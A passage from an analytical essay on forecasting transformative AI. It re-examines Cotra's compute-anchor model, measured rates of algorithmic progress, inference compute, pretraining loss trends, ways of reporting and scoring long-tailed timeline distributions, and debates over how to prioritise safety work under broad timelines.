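She then slowed this rate to a halving every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. Many researchers had worked directly on ImageNet, a narrow test, but nobody could tune their methods on a transformative model that did not exist. Such a model might also need progress in several abilities at once, such as vision, language and movement.

Her adjustment was in the wrong direction. Alexander points to later research showing that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2019, matching a network from 2012 was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with less compute.

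Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each input) cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A study that fixes the target at 2012 performance tests every method in small runs, so it would miss most of a gain like this.

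A more recent experiment on language models also found slow progress at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's public training recipes with each year's public datasets from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, whereas a threefold yearly gain would have cut it 729-fold.

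Patel and Han think model research mattered mainly because it made larger runs possible, since older designs would have become unstable or run out of memory. Their experiment could not detect that benefit. It may also exaggerate the value of better data, which probably helps a large network with spare capacity less. The right multiplier for a frontier run could therefore be well above 44, but no single multiplier holds at every scale.

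### The caps on future gains

Cotra also limited how far algorithms could improve on their 2020 level. The limit depended on the anchor, and at the rates she assumed, algorithms would not reach any of the limits before 2040. With threefold improvement a year, they would have reached several already.

| Anchor | Cotra's halving time | Largest total gain | Year reached at her rate | Year reached at threefold a year |
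|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100× | 2043 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100× | 2040 | 2024 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000× | 2050 | 2026 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000× | 2040 | 2026 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000× | 2047 | 2028 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000× | 2053 | 2030 |

Cotra's median requirement, about 10^35 FLOP, is twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute, so her median date is roughly the year when effective compute has grown by twelve orders since 2020. A forecaster who corrects the rate but keeps the caps gets a quite different date from one who drops both the rate and the caps.

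| Assumption | Growth a year | Twelve orders complete |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's own rates | 2.5× | 2051 |
| Algorithms at the unadjusted ImageNet rate | 3.1× | 2044 |
| Algorithms at threefold a year | 5.6× | 2036 |
| Every input as measured | 10.7× | 2032 |
| Every input as measured, with algorithmic gains capped at 1,000× | 10.7×, then 3.6× | 2036 |

The first row roughly reproduces Cotra's published median, which suggests that the shortcut is fair. Her downward adjustment to the ImageNet rate moved the forecast about seven years later, and using ImageNet as a source moved it another eight. Alexander thought that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to today's expectations. By this calculation, the correction leaves a gap of about four years, which longer training runs and faster spending account for.

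The 2032 date also requires algorithms to improve about 400,000-fold from 2020, far beyond the cap on any anchor. If Cotra was right that the gains would run out at 1,000-fold, developers would have to supply the other nine orders of magnitude with chips alone. They would need a training run of 10^32 FLOP by 2036, 200,000 times the compute used for Grok 4, and the limits on chip production and power make that very unlikely.

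### Crox changed the requirement as well

Alexander credits the 2030 forecast to the new growth rates, but Crox made two changes of similar size and thought the second was more debatable.

Davidson's model originally forecast that AI would automate the whole economy in about 2040. Updating only the growth rates, to Epoch AI's figures, moved the date to late 2034. Crox then lowered the compute requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude, from 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms to 2 × 10^32, based on a judgement that the systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had estimated that going from 1 per cent of tasks to all of them would take six orders of magnitude more compute. Crox put the late 2024 systems at about 10^27 effective FLOP. Because they were already past 1 per cent, they had a little over five orders of magnitude left to go, which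 gives a requirement of about 2 × 10^32.

Lowering the requirement alone would have given a forecast of 2032, and changing the growth rates as well gave late 2028. Crox then allowed for growth to slow and considered faster and slower scenarios, whose forecasts averaged 2030. In the fastest scenario, AI can do every task by the end of 2026, which will almost certainly not happen.

Only the move from 2040 to 2034 is based on measured growth. The rest depends on the 2.5 per cent figure, which Crox admits is hard to support with data, and on Davidson's gap of six orders of magnitude. If AI could do only 1 per cent of the tasks in late 2024 and the gap is eight orders of magnitude, the compute requirement rises to about 10^35.

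### Where 2026 falls on the requirement distribution

At a rate of threefold a year, algorithms have improved about 730-fold since 2020. A training run the size of Grok 4's, still the largest on Epoch AI's list, therefore counts as 3.6 × 10^29 effective FLOP with 2026 algorithms. OpenAI's run for GPT-6 Astra may have been larger, and if it was five times as large, it counts as 1.8 × 10^30.

The next table shows how much this depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Its last two columns use the same illustrative mixture of Cotra's anchors and the same log-uniform spread as the earlier comparison.

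| Algorithmic gain a year | Gain, 2020–2026 | A run the size of Grok 4, in effective FLOP | Chance it is enough, mixture | Chance it is enough, log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Cotra's assumption) | 5 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 5% | 9% |
| 1.9× (Patel and Han's small runs) | 44 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 8% | 14% |
| 3× (Epoch AI's central estimate) | 730 | 3.6 × 10^29 | 12% | 21% |
| 6× (top of Epoch AI's interval) | 47,000 | 2.3 × 10^31 | 22% | 32% |

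In every row, the most likely result by 2026 was that transformative AI had not arrived, so its absence barely tests the distribution. Kokotajlo's view implied about a 25 per cent chance that 10^29 FLOP would be enough, and Cotra's mixture gives 10 per cent. If 10^29 FLOP has proved insufficient, the odds shift towards Cotra by a factor of only 1.2 (0.90/0.75). If Brockman is right that AGI already exists, it took an amount of compute that Cotra's weights gave only a 12 to 16 per cent chance of being enough. That would be mild evidence that she put too much weight on high compute requirements.

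Because AI agents already complete tasks that take people hours, Alexander rules out the anchor with a horizon of seconds and doubts that AGI will need a horizon of years. But Cotra's effective horizon describes the feedback a network needs during training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. A network that learned mostly by predicting the next word and can now do a day's programming is evidence that short training horizons are enough, which supports the short-horizon anchor.

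Alexander also observes that the high and low anchors cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result. That is true of the median, but the near-term probabilities change more. With the medium-horizon anchor alone, the chance that 3.6 × 10^29 FLOP is enough falls from 12 to 5 per cent.

### Does compute spent on answering break the yardstick?

Training compute does not include the computation a model does when someone uses it. That mattered little when Cotra wrote, because models answered straight away. Reasoning models can use thousands of times more computation on a hard question than on an easy one, so what a model can do now depends on both the compute used to train it and the compute used to answer.

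Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI benchmarks began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and developers reinforce what works. The compute used for reinforcement learning belongs in the training total, but a measure based on pretraining alone would miss it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. If those are scores on Epoch AI's index, the gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the faster pace.

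AI progress sped up in 2024 by enough to affect the forecast. Alexander accepts that there was a kink but thinks it was probably too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. If progress has run 90 per cent faster since April 2024, AI has gained about 2.4 extra years of progress at the old pace. Effective compute grows by about an order of magnitude a year, so those extra years add two to three orders of magnitude, nearly as much as the whole algorithmic gain since 2020. Counting them would put 2026 near 10^32 effective FLOP, where the mixture gives a 27 per cent chance of success instead of 12 per cent.

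One critic who replied to Alexander thought the kink was the kind of shift Yudkowsky had warned about, because it changed what a given amount of compute could achieve. Each earlier generation of GPT models had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than 10 times as much as GPT-4. Another participant defended Cotra, arguing that the compute used to answer questions soon costs more than hiring a person, so developers can't keep increasing it as they did training compute. Outside narrow fields, the participant argued, it amounts to a one-time gain of perhaps two years.

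Whether it is a one-time gain depends on how fast the cost of answers is rising. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the view in its title. One reader suggested checking whether the cost of completing METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does. If it does, AI is getting more expensive relative to the human labour it replaces, and the trend can't last.

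Training compute can still serve as the measure if a forecaster also limits the computation used per answer. For example, the requirement could be the training compute for a system that does the work for no more than a person would charge. Without such a limit, a modest training run followed by an enormous amount of computation per answer might also meet the target, and the requirement would be a trade-off between the two instead of a single number.

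### Faster pretraining in 2026

OpenAI has since published pretraining data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) gave the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, tested on code kept out of training. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a network predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Under standard scaling laws, they would have expected a slowdown.

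These lines imply that more than half of the improvement since late 2022 came in the last nine months. Mowshowitz infers in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Pretraining then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards.

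The commenter gw proposed an unexciting explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work. Its model of about March 2026 then combined the research accumulated over that time, and a few larger runs followed quickly because the chips were already there. If so, the average since 2022, about 0.05 a year, is a better guide to the future than the recent slope. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and it changed how it splits text into units between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains much.

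Anthropic's figures help only a little. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss a good predictor of how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds.

There is a similar dispute about the speed-up at Anthropic that led the AI Futures Project to 2027. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread begun in 2024, separates the benchmark scores by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and neither company sped up twice. On this view, Anthropic may have got the benefit of reasoning training a year later than OpenAI, which would explain its speed-up without AI accelerating AI research.

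If the speed-up is a delayed benefit from reasoning training, Anthropic's trend in 2027 should be steeper but steady. If AI is speeding up its own development, the trend should keep getting steeper. Until there is more data, the group's revision of a year or more depends heavily on METR's estimate of how much of the speed-up AI caused.

Even with a reliable loss curve, forecasters would not know how much compute AI requires. Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Similarly, forecasters can estimate fairly well how much effective compute AI has reached, but they still have to guess how much a given ability requires.

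### The argument over the method

Alexander thinks most of Cotra's approach has held up. In his view, compute drove progress, better algorithms acted like a multiplier on compute, and with two inputs corrected, her model would have produced a forecast that still looked good six years later. He concedes that Yudkowsky was closer on dates. Yudkowsky had reasoned that AI would arrive before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded early or because researchers found something better first. Alexander thinks deep learning is succeeding early and that researchers have not yet found something better.

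The critic who raised answering-time compute objected to the method itself. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel. Five such guesses usually give an answer within a factor of five. A single guess with no bound on its error makes the product unreliable, and the critic thought the compute requirement was that kind of guess. Another participant compared Cotra's 169 pages to the $5 part of a bill from a retired engineer, who charged $5 for making a chalk mark on a broken machine and $495 for knowing where to put it.

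Kokotajlo recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet when it came out, changing the inputs to values that seemed more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. A model that gives one careful user 2030 and another 2050 adds little beyond what each puts in. A critic took his account to mean that intuition had determined the parameters, but Kokotajlo thought the model had mostly changed the intuitions. Either way, the spreadsheet showed which inputs people disagreed about, including the rate of algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI later measured.

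A commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post suspected that social pressure had fixed Cotra's answer in advance, because a later date was more respectable in 2020. If she had got algorithms right, the commenter argued, she might have adjusted something else. The commenter noted that her 2022 update shortened the forecast through about five changes, none of them simply a faster algorithmic rate. Cotra attributed those changes mostly to further thought and conversation, not to events. Alexander replied that she had little freedom on algorithms, since only one study existed. In fact, Cotra also knew of a 2013 study by Grace covering six fields, but it was mostly not about machine learning, and its rates were similar or slower, so using it would not have improved her forecast.

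Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it used a wide distribution for the compute requirement but single values for the rates at which prices and algorithms change. Cotra gave transformative AI an 8 per cent chance before 2030. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the largest run would reach about 2 × 10^33 effective FLOP by then, and the illustrative mixture gives that amount a 36 per cent chance of being enough. If she had assigned a one-in-four chance to growth that fast, her estimate would have risen to about 15 per cent with the same anchors.

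## How should the endless part of the distribution be reported and used?

A forecaster who cannot name the largest possible compute requirement can still report most of what a reader needs, including percentiles, the probability that the requirement falls in each band of compute, and the probability that it is out of reach. These are all finite, but some depend much more than others on the ceiling she assumes. The mean is not useful, because it is either infinite or determined by that ceiling.

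### One distribution, reported several ways

Suppose developers have reached 10^30 effective FLOP without success, and a forecaster expects the largest run to reach at most 10^40 by 2100. She reserves some probability for requirements above a chosen ceiling and spreads the rest evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10^30 and that ceiling. The table shows her report under three assumptions about the part of the distribution she knows least about.

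| Reported figure | Ceiling 10^41, 10% above | Ceiling 10^48, 10% above | Ceiling 10^41, 25% above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile (FLOP) | 10^31.2 | 10^32 | 10^31.5 |
| Median (FLOP) | 10^36.1 | 10^40 | 10^37.3 |
| 90th percentile (FLOP) | 10^41 | 10^48 | none |
| Between 10^30 and 10^32 | 16% | 10% | 14% |
| Between 10^32 and 10^36 | 33% | 20% | 27% |
| Between 10^36 and 10^40 | 33% | 20% | 27% |
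| Above 10^40, so out of reach this century | 18% | 50% | 32% |

Raising the ceiling by seven orders of magnitude moves the 10th percentile by less than one order of magnitude and the median by almost four. The 90th percentile in the first two columns is the ceiling itself, so it reflects only what the forecaster assumed.

If developers can meet the requirement this century, all three versions give a 20 per cent chance that it lies below 10^32, a 40 per cent chance for each of the next two bands, and a median of 10^35. Their different ceilings change only the last row. The forecaster can therefore report the out-of-reach probability separately, along with the supply forecast it depends on, and then give percentiles for the remaining cases. Those percentiles are identical across the versions only because the probability is spread evenly. If she used a bell curve, moving its centre would change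 both the out-of-reach probability and the percentiles.

Published forecasts differ most in this leftover probability. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* lists the forecasts Karnofsky relied on. Surveys of AI experts left about 31 per cent for transformative AI arriving after 2100 or never. Cotra's report left about 20 per cent, half of which she reserved for the chance that the compute required exceeds every anchor. Davidson's method of counting past failures left about 82 per cent.

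People who use forecasts often cut the tail off instead. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an economic model of how households save when they expect transformative AI, stops its distribution of arrival dates at 60 years to keep the computation feasible. This does little harm if the modeller keeps the remainder as a separate outcome. If she drops it and scales up the rest to total 100 per cent, every earlier date becomes more likely. In the table's second column, dropping the last row and rescaling would double the chance of each band below 10^40.

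### Uncertain growth rates

According to Astral Codex Ten, Hobbhahn thought Cotra's fixed growth rates made her forecast overconfident, and he wanted distributions that could change over time. He widened his own forecast by hand for the same reason.

The forecaster in the table's first column provides an example of how uncertainty about growth affects the dates. Suppose first that effective compute grows by exactly half an order of magnitude a year (about 3.2-fold) until it reaches 10^40. Then suppose she gives that rate a 50 per cent chance, half the speed (1.8-fold a year) 25 per cent, and twice the speed (10-fold a year) 25 per cent.

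| Chance that AI has arrived | Fixed growth | Uncertain growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 50% | 12.2 years | 11.6 years |
| 80% | 19.6 years | 36 years |

The median barely changes, but the late end moves 17 years later, because slower growth delays AI by more years than growth that is faster by the same amount brings it forward. The early end moves little here only because the probability is spread evenly across compute requirements. Cotra's distribution has little probability at low requirements and much more at higher ones, so a chance of fast growth affects the early end more. That is why, in the earlier calculation, a one-in-four chance of fast growth nearly doubled her probability for the years before 2030.

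Alexander thinks that distributions on these inputs would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, in which the forecaster varies each input across its plausible range and records how far the answer moves. He thinks this would have shown algorithmic progress to be a crucial input. That is plausible, but only if the range for algorithmic progress had been wide enough. The evidence Cotra had in 2020 suggested that the compute needed for a task halved every 13 to 36 months, a gain of 1.9-fold to 1.3-fold a year, which is well below the measured rate. Even the fastest published rate would have moved her median only to about 2042. A forecaster who sets ranges from a handful of studies should make them considerably wider than the spread of the studies' results.

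The rates may also change. The slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modelled would delay month-long tasks at 80 per cent reliability by seven years.

A distribution over a model's inputs doesn't cover the possibility that the model itself is wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that compute models have the advantage of resting on measurable quantities, but that they assume a step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI that nobody has demonstrated. It adds that companies keep some of their algorithmic gains secret, which makes the trend harder to forecast. Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, found it easy to imagine transformative AI taking much more or much less time than Cotra's model implies, for instance if neuroscience inspired a better algorithm. A forecaster can allow for this only by using judgement to move some probability to both ends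 of the distribution.

### Scoring a forecast before the event

We can compare forecasts of transformative AI before it arrives, because each year that passes without it is an outcome to which the forecasters gave different probabilities.

The comparison needs a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets her best average score by reporting what she believes. A score equal to the probability she gave to what happened is not proper. The *Scores FAQ* on the forecasting website Metaculus shows this with a fair die. Someone who honestly gives a six a 17 per cent chance averages 0.72, while someone who says 5 per cent averages 0.80. The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of that probability, removes the incentive to exaggerate. It is always zero or negative, and higher is better.

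Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in each year, if it has not arrived already, and another gives it 5 per cent.

| What happens | Probability and score, 20% a year | Probability and score, 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in three years | 51%, −0.67 | 86%, −0.15 |
| AI arrives in the third year | 12.8%, −2.06 | 4.5%, −3.10 |

Scoring each year separately and adding the scores gives the same totals, because the yearly probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. Three years without an arrival shift the odds towards the second forecaster by a factor of 1.7, while an arrival in the third year shifts them towards the first by a factor of 2.8.

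Scoring can still reward distorted forecasts if the event closes the question early. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, a question that can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the end. If the average covered only the days up to the landing, forecasters would gain by starting near 100 per cent and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore gives each remaining day a score of zero and includes it in the average.

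Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, worked out which summaries of a forecast anyone can score fairly at a fixed cutoff date, when many of the events have not happened yet. They work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where the event might be a river reaching flood level. Percentiles and the intervals between them can be scored fairly, but the mean cannot. Two forecasts can give the same probabilities for every date up to the cutoff but have different means because they differ on later dates, so nothing observed by the cutoff can show which mean was better. The method also works when a forecaster gives some probability to the event never happening.

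Rating AI forecasters only on the milestones AI has already reached is also unfair because it favours people who expect everything early. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products failing over time and stopped after four months, when about 21 per cent had failed. When they scored forecasters on those failures alone, one who always predicted failure too early beat an unbiased one with the same information.

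None of these scores tests the tail beyond the cutoff date. Two forecasters, one who thinks AI will arrive in 2060 and one who thinks it will never arrive, get identical scores until their yearly probabilities differ. A single event also gives little evidence in the years before it happens, so most of the useful scoring has to use related quantities observable every year, such as growth in compute, revenue and time horizons.

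Prediction markets offer another way to reward a long-range forecast early. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* imagines a bet on whether the world will have warmed by at least two degrees by 2121. Someone who expects fast warming and buys "yes" at 50 cents can sell at 80 cents ten years later if the temperature has risen as fast as she expected. This works only if information arrives gradually. Data on compute trends does, but what it implies about the compute AI requires may become clear only near the end. Until then, the price reflects other traders' opinions.

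### Broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, published by the research organisation Forethought in March 2026, Toby Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing between early and late ones. His forecast is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were bad. His median is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

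Ord gives two reasons for such a wide range. First, well-informed people disagree, so a narrow forecast requires great confidence that those who disagree with it are mistaken. Second, most forecasters have wide distributions themselves, including those known for predicting early dates. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. In a set of leading forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every forecast had at least 50 years between its 10 and 90 per cent points. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) surveyed the main forecasts and concluded that they support a wide range of dates.

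Disagreement among experts is weaker evidence than it looks if they have all read the same few reports. Past revisions to forecasts support Ord better. Over five years, the average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5, so the typical forecaster had been much too sure of a late date. But those revisions also favour earlier dates, and Kokotajlo's group has moved its dates forward since the essay appeared.

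Ord objects to publishing a single year because most people hear "four years" as "three to five". If the year passes without the predicted AI, they will conclude that the forecasters were wrong. Kokotajlo's distribution is easier to understand as a 28 per cent chance of AI arriving during the present US presidential term, 35 per cent during the next, 13 per cent during the one after and 24 per cent later. When a reader asked how to explain this to people who don't think in distributions, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another reader preferred to give the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th, much as American colleges report the test scores of the students they admit.

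Ord recommends hedging against transformative AI arriving early, when the world would be least prepared, without giving up projects that take years to produce results. A book, for example, needs about five years to have an effect. Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. If someone's best option takes five to ten years, Ord guesses it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

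This calculation needs only the probability that AI arrives before the project pays off, so it doesn't matter whether the rest of the distribution ends in 2100 or never. The result does depend on whose forecast is used. On Kokotajlo's figures, a project that pays off at the end of the next presidential term, in January 2033, keeps 37 per cent of its value, so it has to be at least 2.7 times as good as a quick alternative. On Ord's, a five-year project has to be only 1.25 times as good.

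### Do early dates deserve extra weight?

One AI safety researcher agreed with much of the essay but thought most people in the field should still focus on early dates. The researcher gave full automation of AI research a 50 per cent chance within five years. They argued that work aimed at early arrival would affect the outcome more if that scenario comes true, because fewer people have prepared for it, the situation is more dangerous, and it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like today's. They also argued that work done for early dates tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

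The expected value of work aimed at a given period depends on the probability of arrival in that period multiplied by the work's leverage. If, like Ord, someone puts the chance of arrival within five years at one in five, work aimed at those years deserves priority when its leverage is more than four times that of later work. If they put the chance at 50 per cent, any advantage in leverage is enough. Much of the disagreement about leverage therefore comes from disagreement about arrival dates.

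Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that a future in which people keep control of AI would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, partly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Cutting the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario could therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

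The note concludes that efforts to prevent a takeover probably have most leverage if AI is 2 to 10 years away. Experienced researchers who can start now should aim at the early part of that range, and funders at the later part, because money is hard to spend well in a hurry. Efforts to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, probably have most leverage if AI is more than ten years away. Resources can also grow. The note gives a rate of 10 to 25 per cent a year for the effective altruism community, which would multiply its resources by two to six over eight years. These estimates rest largely on judgement, but they are enough to show that work doesn't always have more leverage if AI arrives early.

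Ord believed that people working on AI risk were already hedging strongly against early arrival, and might even be betting on it. One commenter disagreed, arguing that too much of the work goes into making AI safe and too little into delaying it, even though early arrival leaves less time for safety work to succeed. Research on AI's other problems also seldom asks how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. If that is right, the field puts much of its effort into early scenarios without being well prepared for them.

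### When to publish no number

Some people think a forecast this uncertain should not include a number. One participant in the 2026 discussion of Cotra's report was an analyst who had been asked in 2015 to estimate the 2025 market for carbon-fibre parts in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by more than a factor of 1,000. The analyst explained this in the introduction and published a flowchart of what might happen and how to respond, instead of an estimate. On this view, Cotra's calculation was worth doing privately, but publishing an estimate with so many caveats was a mistake. Qureshi, who wrote a mainly qualitative report on the case for early AI, left out a planned model because it was "wildly sensitive" to small changes in its inputs.

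The usual answer is that people have to act anyway, and their actions imply a forecast. The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, as Alexander calls it, is to reason that because nobody can be sure, everything will probably stay normal. Ord compares it to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because some experts expect it to stay quiet. The implied forecast can be quite precise. Someone who spends five years on a book instead of doing a quick project, and thinks the book would be 1.25 times as valuable if AI doesn't arrive first, is acting as though the chance of AI arriving within five years is below 20 per cent.

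That answer works against someone who refuses to think about probabilities, but the carbon-fibre analyst did not refuse. A range with a plan for each part of it is more useful than a median that would move by decades with small changes in the inputs. Whether three orders of magnitude of uncertainty is too much to give a single number also depends on how fast compute is growing. If it grows tenfold a year, developers cross three orders of magnitude in three years, so a forecast that vague about the requirement can still be useful about dates. If it grows 1.3-fold a year, they would need 26 years, and a single date would be of little use to a planner.
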